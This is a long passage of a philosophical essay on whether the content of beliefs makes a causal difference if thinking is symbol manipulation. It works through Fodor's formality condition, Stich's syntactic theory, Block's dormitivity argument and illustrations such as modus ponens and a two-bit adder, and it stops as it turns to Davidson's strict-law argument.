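# Whether the Content of Mental States Makes a Causal Difference if Thinking Is Symbol Manipulation

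## What it means for a meaning to be a cause

Beliefs and desires are about things, and everyday explanations of behaviour rely on what they are about, as in "he took an umbrella because he thought it would rain." In the philosophy of mind, the problem of content causation is whether this "aboutness" makes any causal difference to what people do, and if so, how. The problem is most pressing for the computational theory of mind, which holds that thinking consists of operations on symbols and that these operations depend on the symbols' shapes, and it arises equally for any machine that works this way.

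Take Ana, who walks to the kitchen because she believes there is milk in the fridge. On the computational theory her belief is a string of symbols that her brain stores, and her wish for milk is another string. Write the first as IN(MILK, FRIDGE) and the second as HAVE(MILK). A mechanism in her brain applies a rule: when there is a string of the form IN(x, y) among the beliefs, and HAVE(x) among the desires with the same mark in place of x, add GO-TO(y) to the plans. The two marks match, GO-TO(FRIDGE) joins the plans, and Ana gets up. To apply the rule, the mechanism has to detect only whether one mark has the same shape as another. "Shape" is a loose word here. In a computer it would be a pattern of voltages and in a brain perhaps a pattern of firing, and any physical difference that the mechanism can pick up will do. (If real brains compute over symbols at all, they surely use nothing so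 simple.)

There are now two accounts of why Ana walked. One is that she thought there was milk in the fridge. The other is that a string of a certain shape fitted a rule for strings of that shape. Both look true, and it is unclear what the first adds to the second.

### Content and vehicle

The content of a state or symbol is what it is about, or what it represents as being so. A state or symbol can be true or false, accurate or inaccurate, because of its content. The content of Ana's belief is that there is milk in the fridge. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, in her case the stored string. People use the word "belief" for both, which causes a lot of confusion. The vehicle is somewhere in Ana's skull, but the content has no location. The content itself may be false, while a pattern of neurons can be false only because of what it means.

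The milk itself is a third thing. In *How Does Mind Matter?*, the philosopher Gerard O'Brien separates the "representing vehicle" from the "represented object", which here is the milk. If Ana's flatmate finished the milk last night, there is no object, but Ana still walks to the kitchen, and her belief has the same content it would have if the milk were there. This is why explanations of behaviour cite what people believe, and cite the facts only to explain how they came to believe it.

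A syntactic property is a feature of a symbol that one can specify without saying what the symbol means, such as its shape, its length, or its place in a string. IN(MILK, FRIDGE) has the syntactic property of beginning with IN. Semantic properties involve meaning, such as being about milk or being true. In public languages the two kinds vary independently. English "milk" and Spanish "leche" have different spellings and the same meaning, while the letters g-i-f-t mean a present in English and poison in German. It is harder to say whether the two kinds can also vary independently inside a thinker. The argument that content makes no causal difference relies on the insensitivity premise, the claim that computation responds only to syntactic properties and never to content.

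### Events and their properties

The problem of mental causation was originally about souls. In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how an immaterial soul could move a body, when moving a body seemed to require contact. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), the dominant view now is that if the mind is a thing at all, it is a physical thing such as the brain, and on that view there is nothing especially odd about a mental event making an arm go up. So everyone in the dispute over content can agree that Ana's belief caused her walk, but they disagree about which of the belief's properties helped cause it.

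The American philosopher Fred Dretske supplied the standard illustration. A soprano sings a word on a high note, and a glass shatters because of the sound's pitch and loudness. Every piece of glass has a natural resonant frequency, as Scientific American's *Fact or Fiction?* explains, and a loud enough note at that frequency can shake the glass apart. The word also has a meaning, but Dretske wrote of such sounds in his 1988 book that "their meaning is irrelevant to their having this effect" (quoted in *Dretske and the causality of reasons*). The glass would still have broken if the soprano had sung a nonsense syllable at the same pitch and volume, but it probably would have survived if she had sung the same word much lower.

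Philosophers call a property of a cause causally relevant when the cause has its effect because of that property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of Alice, who sneezes and gives Bob her cold. Her sneeze was both a loud noise and an emission of a virus. Since these are one event, the loud noise, strictly speaking, caused Bob's cold. But its loudness had nothing to do with his falling ill.

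Causal relevance is always relevance to a particular feature of the effect. When a square paperweight falls into soft clay, to use an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its shape accounts for the outline of the dent and its mass accounts for the depth, while its colour accounts for neither. Similarly, if the soprano sings the word "Fire!", its meaning is irrelevant to what happens to the glass but seems highly relevant to the audience's leaving the hall. But the audience leaves because of what happens in the listeners' brains, and the question about Ana applies equally to them.

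The worry about Ana is that the content of her belief may be related to her walking as the meaning of the sung word is related to the breaking of the glass. The content would be a real property of the event that moved her, but it would be epiphenomenal, meaning that it made no causal difference to anything else. An older form of epiphenomenalism holds that mental events themselves cause nothing. The psychologist Daniel Wegner defended something close to it for conscious willing, drawing on experiments by Benjamin Libet and others to argue that unconscious processes cause our actions. Such experiments bear on which events start an action, but they don't settle which properties of those events make a causal difference.

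### Content that depends on the surroundings

With the soprano, we can change the meaning while keeping the pitch the same. To make the same comparison with Ana, we would have to change what her string means without changing the string.

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth, with a duplicate of each inhabitant, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, which nobody could tell from water without a laboratory. Oscar on Earth and his duplicate on Twin Earth are alike on the inside, and neither knows any chemistry. Yet Oscar's word "water" refers to H2O and his duplicate's refers to XYZ, so the same sentence can be true when one of them says it and false when the other does.

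Human bodies are mostly water, so the two cannot strictly be duplicates, but readers usually overlook this. The same story can be told about Ana. Suppose the white liquid in Twin Earth's fridges looks and tastes like milk but differs from it chemically. Twin-Ana's brain stores a string with the same shape as Ana's, IN(MILK, FRIDGE), but hers is about the other liquid. Both women get up and walk to the kitchen.

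Putnam's case depends on the physical environment. Beginning in 1979, Tyler Burge argued that the linguistic habits of a thinker's community matter too. Such content is called broad content, which depends partly on the thinker's surroundings or history, so internal duplicates can differ in it. Narrow content would be content that internal duplicates always share, and philosophers disagree about whether there is any.

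Having a broad content is an extrinsic property, one that a thing has because of its relations to other things. Dretske compared it to being a genuine coin. A coin is a genuine quarter because a United States mint struck it. A counterfeit can match its size, weight and metal but lacks that history.

O’Brien sets out the difficulty as three widely accepted theses that cannot all be true:

1. Mental states cause behaviour in virtue of their contents.
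2. The intrinsic properties of the brain do not determine those contents.
3. The brain causes behaviour in virtue of its intrinsic properties.

The difficulty about symbols is separate from O'Brien's clash, although writers often discuss the two together. If all content were narrow, thesis 2 would be false and the clash would disappear, but one could still ask whether a mechanism that matches shapes is sensitive to what the shapes mean.

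### Supervenience and multiple realisation

One kind of property supervenes on another when there can be no difference of the first kind without a difference of the second. The picture on a screen supervenes on the pixels, since two screens that match pixel for pixel show the same picture. The reverse does not hold, because a technician can alter a few pixels and the screen will still show the same face. Philosophers who take the mind to be physical generally hold that mental properties supervene on physical ones. Ana and Twin-Ana have matching brains but beliefs with different contents, so broad content does not supervene on the brain alone. It may still supervene on the brain together with its surroundings and past. Either way, showing that content supervenes on something physical does not settle whether content causes anything.

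In multiple realisation, one higher-level property has many possible physical bases. The usual example is pain, which humans, cats and octopuses may all feel, although a human brain in pain is in a different state from a cat's, and perhaps a dramatically different one from an octopus's. Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. They conclude that being in pain cannot be the same property as being in any one neural state. Multiple realisation is compatible with supervenience, which rules out different mental states on the same complete physical basis but allows the same mental state on different bases.

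Ana's belief that there is milk in the fridge might have one physical basis in her brain and a different one in her neighbour's brain or in a robot. Syntactic properties are also multiply realisable, since the string IN(MILK, FRIDGE) is the same whether it is written in chalk on a board or stored as charge in a chip. Ana's case therefore involves three distinct levels: the neurons, the string and the content. Disputes about causation have concerned how content is related to the string and how either is related to the neurons.

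### Efficacy, relevance and explanation

When philosophers argue about whether the content of Ana's belief "matters", they may be answering any of three questions.

1. Is content causally efficacious? That is, does it do the producing itself, as the pitch does with the glass?
2. Is content causally relevant in some weaker sense, so that it makes a difference to the effect even though some other property does the producing?
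3. Is content needed in explanation? Would an account of Ana's behaviour that left it out be missing something?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the distinction between causal efficacy and a weaker causal relevance to Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, who drew it in papers of 1988 and 1990. For example, when a sealed flask cracks because the water in it is boiling, particular molecules break the glass by striking it at the spot where it gives way. The boiling does not add to their impact, but it ensures that some molecules will strike hard enough. If those particular ones had missed, others would have cracked the flask a moment later. Applied to Ana, the model implies that the shape of the string causes her to move, and that her having a belief with that content ensures, given how she is built and where she lives, that some suitable shape is there to do so.

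Whether content explains behavior is a separate question from whether it causes behavior, because some explanations cite no cause at all. A host fails to seat eleven guests in equal numbers at two tables because eleven is odd, but the oddness of eleven is not a cause of the failure. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* defends the view that reasons can also explain without being causes. In its example, a man on his way to a friend's house posts a letter for his wife, who asked him because he was going out anyway. The paper holds that his visit to the friend helps make the posting understandable, although the reason that caused it was his wife's request. The example is imperfect, since his going out is plainly part of the causal history of the posting. But the position is intelligible, and anyone who holds it can accept that content has no causal role and still explain what people do by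 their reasons. At the other extreme, philosophers such as Burge take causally relevant properties to be simply the ones that figure in our best causal explanations, so for them the two questions nearly coincide.

A property that is efficacious is also relevant, but the converse does not hold. Being needed in an explanation guarantees efficacy only if the explanation works by citing what produces the effect. So someone can deny that content is efficacious and still think it relevant and indispensable to explanation.

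The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "causally relevant" and "causally efficacious" interchangeably, whereas the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reserves efficacy for events and relevance for properties. The claim that content is not efficacious is therefore startling in the Stanford usage but nearly a truism in the Internet Encyclopedia's.

### What hangs on the answer

Suppose Ana knows that her phone is also in the kitchen. She then has two reasons to go there, but she may have gone for the milk without thinking of the phone. Donald Davidson argued influentially in 1963 that the reason she acted on is the one that caused her to act. But a belief is a reason for going to the kitchen only because of its content. If the belief caused her to go by its shape alone, its content played no more part in causing her to go than the meaning of the sung word did in breaking the glass. Dretske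 thought this intolerable. Of beliefs and desires that were not causally relevant to behaviour, he wrote in 1989: "I, for one, fail to see why it would be worth having them".

Much of how we hold people responsible relies on the same assumption. A wink, unlike most blinks, is an action because an intention causes the eyelid to close. Two drivers may turn the wheel through the same angle, one because she believes there is a child in the road and the other because he wants to hit a cyclist. We praise her and prosecute him because of what their mental states were about. If that had no influence on how their hands moved, it is not obvious why it should matter so much to our judgment, though someone who thinks reasons explain actions without causing them would have a reply.

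Psychology also has a stake in this question, because its generalisations typically sort people by the content of their mental states. One such generalisation is that people who fear that something will happen want it not to happen. Economists similarly explain market movements by what traders believe about next month's oil price, and the traders who expect a rise may have little else in common inside their heads. If content made no causal difference, these generalisations could still predict well, provided that content reliably correlated with the actual causes, but they would not identify those causes. To find the causes, psychologists would have to sort people by the shapes of their internal strings or by the state of their neurons. Ana and Twin-Ana would then fall into the same class, although only one of them is looking for milk.

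## 1879 to 1987: how operations on symbol shapes can preserve meaning

The mechanism in Ana's brain only compares marks, yet it sends her to the place where there is milk if her belief is true. The example illustrates a general method. By the middle of the twentieth century, logicians had worked out how to write rules that operate on the shapes of symbols and preserve their meaning, and philosophers and psychologists then used the method to explain thinking.

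The method goes back to 1879, when the German mathematician Gottlob Frege published *Begriffsschrift* ("concept-script"). In an ordinary proof, the reader fills in small steps by intuition, and a mistake can slip in unnoticed. To prevent this, Frege devised a notation in which every step had to follow a stated rule. Someone who had no idea what the formulas meant could still check a proof by seeing whether each line had the right form given the lines above it. Frege himself did not regard the formulas as empty marks, and he later attacked mathematicians who treated arithmetic as a game with signs.

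Logicians now call such a notation a formal system. It has basic symbols, rules for building longer strings out of them, some strings to start from, and rules for writing new strings from old ones (University at Buffalo, *Syntax & Semantics of Formal Systems*, 2010). John Haugeland's *Semantic engines* (1981) compares formal systems to board games. In peg solitaire the colour and weight of the pegs make no difference, and one could play the same game with marbles or, given a big enough board, with helicopters. Haugeland argued that a token's meaning is as irrelevant to the game as its colour.

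### The rule that writes B

Frege relied on one stated rule of inference, which logicians call modus ponens. If a list of strings contains A and also contains A→B, add B to the list. Here A and B may themselves be long strings. A clerk could follow the rule like this:

1. Find a string with an arrow in it.
2. Search the list for a string that matches, mark for mark, whatever stands to the left of the arrow.
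3. If there is one, write whatever stands to the right of the arrow as a new line.

The clerk need not know what the strings mean, or even that they mean anything.

Let each string stand for a statement that is either true or false. Let A→B be false when A is true and B is false, and true otherwise. This is weaker than the everyday "if … then", but it is enough here. There are four possible cases. The last column is for later.

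| Case | A | B | A→B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | true |
| 2 | true | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |
| 4 | false | false | true | false |

A→B is false when A is true and B is false. So if A and A→B are both true, B must be true as well, and the rule that derives B from them never leads from truths to a falsehood. Logicians call such a rule sound, and Haugeland calls it truth-preserving. A proof that starts from truths and uses only sound rules therefore ends in a truth, even if it has a thousand steps.

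Other rules are just as easy to follow but are not sound. For example, a clerk could write A whenever the list contains B and A→B, but in case 3 that rule leads from two truths to a falsehood. Nothing about the shapes makes modus ponens the better rule.

Soundness also guarantees only that what a system proves from true premises is true, not that the system can prove every truth. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system for arithmetic leaves some arithmetical truths unproved. So syntax cannot capture everything about meaning, even in mathematics, although Haugeland reports that most people think this makes no difference to the study of the mind.

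### Adding with voltages

The clerk still has to understand the instructions, so a sceptic could object that the procedure still depends on understanding. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing showed how to do without the clerk. A Turing machine has a tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table. For each state of the machine and each symbol under the head, the table specifies what the head writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes a machine that negates a sentence by erasing the sign for "not" if there is one and writing one in if there isn't. Turing also proved that a single machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape.

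A real circuit shows the same thing without a tape. A two-bit adder adds two numbers, each from 0 to 3. Each number arrives on two wires, one for the twos and one for the units, and each wire carries either a high voltage (H) or a low one (L). The circuit is made of gates. An AND gate outputs H when both inputs are H, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is.

- In the units column, an XOR gate takes the two units wires and sets the units wire of the output. An AND gate takes the same two wires and sets a carry wire.
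- In the twos column there are three wires to deal with, since the carry joins the two inputs. A pair of XOR gates sets the output's twos wire to H if an odd number of the three are at H. Some AND and OR gates set the output's fours wire to H if at least two of them are.

Suppose the inputs are HH and LH. Both units wires are at H, so the units output is L and the carry is H. The twos column then has H, L and a carry of H. Two of the three are H, so the twos output is L and the fours output is H, which makes the full output HLL. If we read H as 1 and L as 0, the circuit has taken 11 and 01 and given 100, which in decimal is 3 + 1 = 4.

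The answer is right for all sixteen pairs of inputs, because in each column the number of high wires equals the column's output plus twice its carry. Write a₁a₀ and b₁b₀ for the inputs, c for the carry and s₂s₁s₀ for the output. Then:

a + b = (a₀ + b₀) + 2(a₁ + b₁) = s₀ + 2(a₁ + b₁ + c) = s₀ + 2s₁ + 4s₂

This is a proof about numbers, and the gates respond to none of it. They respond to voltages.

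### Why the shapes and the meanings match

The match depends on meaning being compositional, so that what a complex string means depends only on what its parts mean and how they fit together. The truth of A→B depends only on the truth of A and of B, and the value of HLL depends only on which wires are high and what each is worth. A few rules can therefore cover any number of strings. Symbols must also keep the same meaning from string to string, because if MILK meant milk in Ana's beliefs and petrol in her desires, her rule would send her to the fridge when she wanted petrol. Horst's *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality* (1996) describes the computational theory as giving thought this structure, with a finite stock of basic mental symbols and rules for combining them.

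The rules must also be sound under the intended interpretation, and they may be unsound under a different one. If the arrow meant "or", modus ponens would be unsound, because in case 2 A and "A or B" are true but B is false. If we read H as 0 and L as 1, the adder's inputs above become 0 and 2 and its output becomes 3. The output is always one too high on this reading, although every gate behaves as before.

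Haugeland describes a system whose symbols are the ten digits and five arithmetical signs, and which produces strings such as =5=1÷. On the usual reading this is gibberish, but there are over a trillion ways to reassign the fifteen meanings among the fifteen marks. One of them turns the string into 9÷9=8. Another turns it into 1+1=2 and makes all the other sample strings true as well. Haugeland concludes that an interpretation that consistently makes a system's output true is rare, and that it reflects a real relation between the marks and the numbers.

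Haugeland's best-known sentence is "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". In context, the claim applies only to systems with true starting points and truth-preserving rules. A machine can produce true results without using the meanings of its symbols only if somebody has chosen the rules to suit the interpretation, or the interpretation to suit the rules. Haugeland called such a machine a "semantic engine", a term he took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

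### From logic to psychology

The idea that thinking might be calculation dates back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who wrote in 1651 that reasoning is "but reckoning". In the twentieth century, researchers developed a way to build machines that reason by calculating. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943 that neurons work much like logic gates. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that used modus ponens, among other methods, to prove 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. Newell and Simon later proposed the physical symbol system hypothesis, that something can think if and only if it is a physical system that manipulates symbols.

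Psychologists who adopted this picture still wanted to talk about content. In a 1984 book, Zenon Pylyshyn described a man who sees a car crash, runs to a telephone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone who knows what the man believes and wants can predict the next digit. A description of his neurons would not make that prediction obvious, and another witness would require a different description. Pylyshyn held that such predictions work because differences in content correspond to differences in the brain's codes, and the physical forms of those codes cause the finger to move.

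Jerry Fodor (1980), in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology*, gave the classic statement of the insensitivity premise, which he called the formality condition. Mental processes, he wrote, have access "only to formal (nonsemantic) properties" of mental representations. He admitted that he couldn't define "formal" precisely, and could say only that formal operations apply to things in terms of their "shapes". The term is a little broader than "syntactic", since rotating a mental image would count as a formal operation even though an image has no obvious syntax.

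The condition is vague but has strong consequences. One can know only what is true, and truth is a semantic property, so psychologists who follow the condition can study belief but not knowledge. Fodor illustrated this with a program by Terry Winograd that carried out typed instructions to stack blocks. There were no blocks, but the programmer had set the machine's memory to what it would have contained if there had been. All the program's "beliefs" were therefore false, which made no difference to how it ran. Fodor also imagined a machine that prints out that Robin Roberts won 28 games when someone types in a question about baseball pitchers. The programmer may take this to be about Roberts, but the machine's computations would be the same if nobody did.

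Fodor had two main arguments for the condition. The first is that people act on how they represent things. Oedipus courts a woman he thinks of as Jocasta, and would behave very differently if he thought of her as his mother, though she is the same woman. Fodor could not see how two representations could have different effects unless they differed in form. The second argument compares two instructions, to do something if P is the case and to do it if you believe that P is the case. They require different things when the belief is false. But nobody trying to follow the first can do anything more than they would do to follow the second, so a mental process cannot detect truth itself.

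### Fodor's argument of 1987

Haugeland had described an old difficulty for any mechanical theory of reasoning. Whether a step is reasonable depends on what the thoughts mean, so it seems that something in the head must understand them to apply the rules, and this inner reasoner would need explaining too. Fodor gave his answer in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He held that to believe something is to have a mental symbol with that meaning stored in a certain way, in what he called the "belief box", and that to think is to go through a causal sequence of such symbols.

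1. Trains of thought are causal processes, and yet the later thoughts tend to make sense in the light of the earlier ones. Someone who believes A and believes that if A then B will often come to believe B.
2. The syntax of a symbol is a physical feature of it, and can determine its effects much as the cut of a key determines which locks it opens.
3. Logic shows that, for many relations between meanings, there are relations between shapes that run parallel to them.
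4. Turing's work shows that a machine can operate on symbols according to such relations between their shapes.
5. So if thoughts are compositional symbols and the brain is a machine of this kind, a purely physical process can go from thought to thought in a way that makes sense, with nobody inside to do the understanding.

As an argument about what is possible, this has no obvious gap, and the adder is already a small instance of it.

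It is weaker evidence about actual brains, which might produce sensible trains of thought in some other way. Colombo (2026), in *Computational Theory of Mind*, notes the standing objection that neural computation does not seem to use language-like symbols, and the standing reply that logical reasoning is hard to explain without them.

Deduction is also only a small part of thinking. Haugeland pointed out that sensible conversation requires relevance and tact as well as truth, and that nobody has rules that preserve those. A machine can follow rules of thumb, such as never trading a queen for a pawn in chess, but then its operations on symbols produce good moves only most of the time. Fodor himself came to doubt that the theory covers general reasoning, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his later work confined it to perception and other specialised processes.

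### What the match leaves open

Even if Fodor was right that the shapes of Ana's strings reliably track their meanings, the meanings might still cause nothing. The adder's input voltages fix its output voltages, and the same circuit would switch in the same way if it had come together by chance and nobody read numbers into it. The adder is on the bench because an engineer built it with numbers in mind. Ana's brain had no engineer, so evolution or learning must have fitted her rules to her meanings, and the 1987 argument does not explain how.

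One of Fodor's own examples sharpens the worry. Sam and Misha each think "I'm ill" using the same string of symbols, but each thought is about the person thinking it, so one may be true while the other is false. Sam and Misha still behave alike, and Fodor concluded that psychologists need to classify the two thoughts together, by form, to explain why. The case of Ana and Twin-Ana has the same structure.

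In the 1980 paper Fodor wrote that mental representations affect behaviour "in virtue of their content", and a few lines later that computations are processes in which representations have their effects "in virtue of their form". To reconcile the two, he required every difference in content to come with a difference in form. This makes content correlate with form, but it does not show that content itself has effects. If every word had its own pitch, a soprano's singing would still break a glass because of the pitch, not the meaning. *Does Semantics Run the Psyche*, a review of *Psychosemantics*, describes Fodor's position as holding that content has causal powers "qua semantic, or more exactly in virtue of its syntactic structure". Those are different claims, and only the one about syntactic structure follows from anything in the logic or the engineering.

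In 1983, Stephen Stich accepted that mental processes depend only on the shapes of symbols and argued that a science of the mind can therefore leave content out. Fodor later tried to give content a causal role by arguing that there are genuine laws about content, which computational mechanisms implement. Other philosophers have since questioned whether computation is purely syntactic.

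## 1970 to 1990: the charge that content is causally idle

Stich concluded in 1983 that a science of the mind could leave content out. Between 1970 and 1990, philosophers produced several arguments that Ana's belief about the milk may well cause her to act, but that its being about milk plays no part in causing the action. Fodor, who wanted to resist this conclusion, named the worry "epiphobia", as Lalor reports in *It Is What You Think* (1997).

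The arguments start from the point, illustrated by the soprano, that only some of a cause's properties are responsible for its effects. Crane's *Mental Causation and Mental Reality* gives the example of a red-hot poker, which burns a hand because of its heat, not its colour. Four arguments, based on the shapes of symbols, physical duplicates, definitions and strict laws, are meant to show that content is like the poker's colour.

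### The argument from shape

1. Every step in a mental computation happens because of the syntactic properties of the representations involved, and never because of their content.
2. A thinker's behaviour is the outcome of mental computations.
3. A property that makes no difference to any step of a process makes no difference to its outcome.
4. So the content of a thinker's representations makes no difference to behaviour.

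The insensitivity premise (1) carries the weight. Premise 2 is just the computational theory of mind, and premise 3 is hard to deny.

The insensitivity premise could mean that the mechanism detects only syntactic properties or, more strongly, that content makes no difference to any step, even indirectly. The logic and engineering behind the computational theory support the weaker claim, but the argument depends on the stronger one. In an old-fashioned thermostat, for example, the switch responds only to how far a metal strip has bent, but the room's temperature still makes a difference to the heating because it bends the strip.

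Content might affect behaviour through a string's shape, as temperature affects the switch through the strip. But we know how heat bends metal, and it is much less clear how being about milk could affect a string. Ana may have the string in her head because she saw a carton in the fridge, but seeing the carton is an ordinary cause, distinct from the string's content. So the thermostat example shows that the argument is incomplete, but not that content affects behaviour.

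The word "shape" is also misleading. Stich (2011), in *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, agrees with the philosopher Michael Devitt that one cannot see the syntax of a brain state by looking at that bit of brain in isolation, as one can see the shape of a formula on paper. A brain state has syntactic structure only because its causal interactions with other states run parallel to formal relations among strings. If so, the claim that mental mechanisms respond to syntax is true almost automatically, since we assign syntax by observing how the mechanisms behave. The claim that they never respond to content does not follow and needs its own defence.

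### The argument from duplicates

Stich's own main argument did not depend on computation. In 1978, in *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis*, he relied on what he called the principle of psychological autonomy: any property that a psychological explanation properly invokes must supervene on the organism's current, internal, physical state. In his 1983 book, *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science*, he supported the principle with the replacement argument. Suppose somebody built an exact physical copy of a person and put it in that person's place. The copy would carry on just as the original would have, so whatever the two do not share seems irrelevant to explaining the behaviour. Applied to Ana, the argument runs:

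1. If an exact physical copy replaced Ana tonight, it would behave just as she would have.
2. If so, any property that Ana has and the copy lacks is irrelevant to explaining her behaviour.
3. Ana's beliefs can have contents that the copy's beliefs lack.
4. So the contents of Ana's beliefs are irrelevant to explaining her behaviour.

Premise 3 comes from thought experiments like Putnam's. In Stich's example, he believes that Eisenhower played golf, and his own duplicate on a distant planet has a matching belief about some other statesman.

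The argument depends mostly on premise 2, and Stich later admitted that he had thought the autonomy principle obvious and had offered little support for it. One objection is that the principle depends on what counts as behaving in the same way. Lalor, drawing on Burge, describes Thrifty Theo, who wants briquets for his grill but doesn't know that they are made of compressed coal dust. He finds a dealer in the yellow pages and trusts him to sell the right thing. In a community that used "briquets" for blocks of some other material, an identical Theo would want and buy those blocks instead. Lalor concludes that the causal powers of Theo's desire depend on the phone book and the dealer as well as on his brain.

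This reply to Stich seems to me too quick, because his replica takes over the original's circumstances. If the other Theo were in the first one's kitchen, he would ring the same dealer and come home with the same bags, though strictly he would not have got what he wanted. The example does show that we often classify behaviour by its objects, and that duplicates do not always behave alike when behaviour is classified that way. Stich held that psychology should use only descriptions of behaviour that fit a person and a replica equally. His critics saw no reason to accept that limit.

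Ana and Twin-Ana may behave alike despite a difference in content, but it also doesn't follow that content is irrelevant. A man of 70 kilos and a man of 80 kilos will both fall through a rotten floorboard. The extra ten kilos make no difference, but weight still does. Similarly, the case of Twin-Ana shows that it makes no difference whether Ana's belief is about milk or about the Twin Earth liquid. It doesn't show that Ana would have walked to the kitchen if her belief had been about nothing at all.

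Lalor describes a stronger worry, that the same neural states might control behaviour in the same way while meaning nothing. The argument for it needs a duplicate whose states have no content. A copy assembled this afternoon comes close, because it has never seen milk, and if content depends on history, its strings may not be about anything yet. But then the argument is only as strong as the theory that content depends on history.

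Colin Allen also argued in 1995 that the fact that any one mental state could lack its content and still have the same effects doesn't imply that all of them could. A counterfeit $20 bill buys as much as a genuine one, but arguably only because the police keep most counterfeits out of circulation. Lalor reports this argument with some sympathy and some doubt.

Fodor instead granted both of Stich's 1978 premises and proposed that psychology use narrow content. Duplicates share narrow content by definition, so the argument from duplicates does not apply to it. Stich objected that sorting mental states by narrow content would leave psychologists unable to state many of the generalisations they need, and proposed sorting the states by syntax instead.

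### Psychology without content

Stich's 1983 proposal, the syntactic theory of the mind, keeps the language of thought and drops the meanings. Beliefs and desires, or whatever replaces them, are brain states. The theorist assigns each state a string of symbols so that the causal relations among the states match formal relations among the strings. The laws of psychology then mention only the strings. The rule in Ana's head is already a law of this kind, because it links IN(x, y) and HAVE(x) to GO-TO(y) without reference to what any of the marks mean. Stich thought that the cognitive psychology of the 1970s already worked like this, and he described it with Fodor's phrase "really a kind of logical syntax (only psychologized)".

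Another reason he gave for dropping content was that ordinary descriptions of belief fail when people are very unlike us. His best-known example is Mrs T, who was a young woman when an assassin killed President McKinley in 1901. Late in life she lost much of her memory. She could still say that McKinley was assassinated, but she could not say whether he was dead, or what an assassination was. There seems to be no good answer to whether she still believed that McKinley was assassinated. A syntactic theorist doesn't need one, and can describe which strings she still has and what they now do.

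Stich officially claimed only that a serious science should not use the notions of belief and desire. This does not imply that nobody has beliefs. Fodor thought the stakes were higher, and wrote that the collapse of ordinary psychology would be "the greatest intellectual catastrophe in the history of our species".

To be worth adopting, the syntactic theory must capture generalisations at least as well as its content-based rival, and Egan (1989) denied that it does. She argued that syntactic theories cannot capture any psychological generalisations that content-based theories miss, and that they seem unable to capture a large class of behavioural regularities that content explains easily. For example, if the strings in the heads of different witnesses to Pylyshyn's car crash interact differently with other strings, a syntactic theorist may have to write a separate law for each witness.

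A more basic objection is that the theory may have no subject matter. Crane argues in *The Language of Thought* that a language of thought cannot have a syntax without a semantics. If he is right, there is no reason to treat brain states as strings of symbols once their meanings are removed.

### The argument from definition

In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue. The explanation is poor because being dormitive is just having some property that causes sleep. Philosophers call this a second-order property, one that a thing has by having some other property that meets a certain condition. Two sleeping pills that work by different chemistry can both be dormitive.

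Block (1990), in *Can the mind change the world?*, used sleeping pills to raise a problem for functionalism. The pill's chemistry puts the patient to sleep, and its dormitivity (its having some property that causes sleep) does not seem to do so as well. He also used the example of a bullfighter's cape, which is provocative because it has some property that provokes bulls. By tradition that property is its red colour, though bulls in fact see red poorly and respond more to movement. In the example, the bull charges because of the colour and not because of the cape's provocativeness, which it is not intelligent enough to notice.

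For functionalists, mental properties are also second-order, since a mental state is whatever has the right causes and effects. So:

1. To believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be in some state or other with certain causes and effects, one of which is going to the fridge when one wants milk.
2. When having a property consists in having some other property with a certain effect, the other property produces the effect and the second-order one does not.
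3. So Ana's believing that there is milk in the fridge does not produce her walk to the fridge.

The argument depends mainly on premise 2, although anyone who rejects functionalism can reject premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons for accepting premise 2. The first is David Hume's view that a cause and its effect are distinct things with no necessary connection between them, whereas being dormitive is connected to causing sleep by definition. The second is that a causal law should be something one could discover, and nobody discovers that things that cause sleep cause sleep.

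Davidson had faced a similar objection in 1963, when philosophers argued that reasons are too closely connected to actions logically to cause them. He replied that "the cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative but true. Logical connections hold between descriptions of events, and one can always redescribe the cause, in this case as the lighting of a match. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this doesn't help the functionalist. An event has many descriptions, but a functional property is nothing more than its place in a network of causes and effects, so it has no independent description.

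Functionalists can instead identify Ana's belief with the particular brain state that plays the role, as David Lewis and David Armstrong did. The belief then causes whatever the brain state causes, but believing that there is milk in the fridge is no longer one property that Ana and a robot both have. Functionalists can also follow Sydney Shoemaker and reject Hume's principle, on the ground that properties are nothing more than the causal powers they give to things. A necessary connection between a property and its effects is then no reason to deny that the property causes them.

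Block's conclusion also covers only the effects that appear in a second-order property's definition. Such a property can have other effects, as when an animal-welfare campaigner learns that the cape is provocative and is provoked by that. If Ana's belief also gives her a headache, the argument doesn't rule out her believing as the cause. But the effects in the definition are the ones that matter most when we explain what people do.

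The argument also applies to the causal role of syntax. If Stich and Devitt are right that the syntactic type of a brain state depends on how it interacts with other states, then being a token of IN(MILK, FRIDGE) is also a functional property. By premise 2, that property does not produce Ana's walk either, and only the physical pattern in her neurons does. Jaegwon Kim reached a similar result with his exclusion argument, developed from 1989, which claims that when a physical cause is sufficient for an effect, no other property helps to cause it.

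### The argument from strict laws

This argument arose as an objection to Davidson. In "Mental Events" (1970) he defended three principles that look inconsistent. Some mental events cause physical events, as when a decision to turn on a light moves a finger. Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers both, meaning a law without exceptions, though it may be probabilistic. And there are no strict laws for predicting or explaining mental events.

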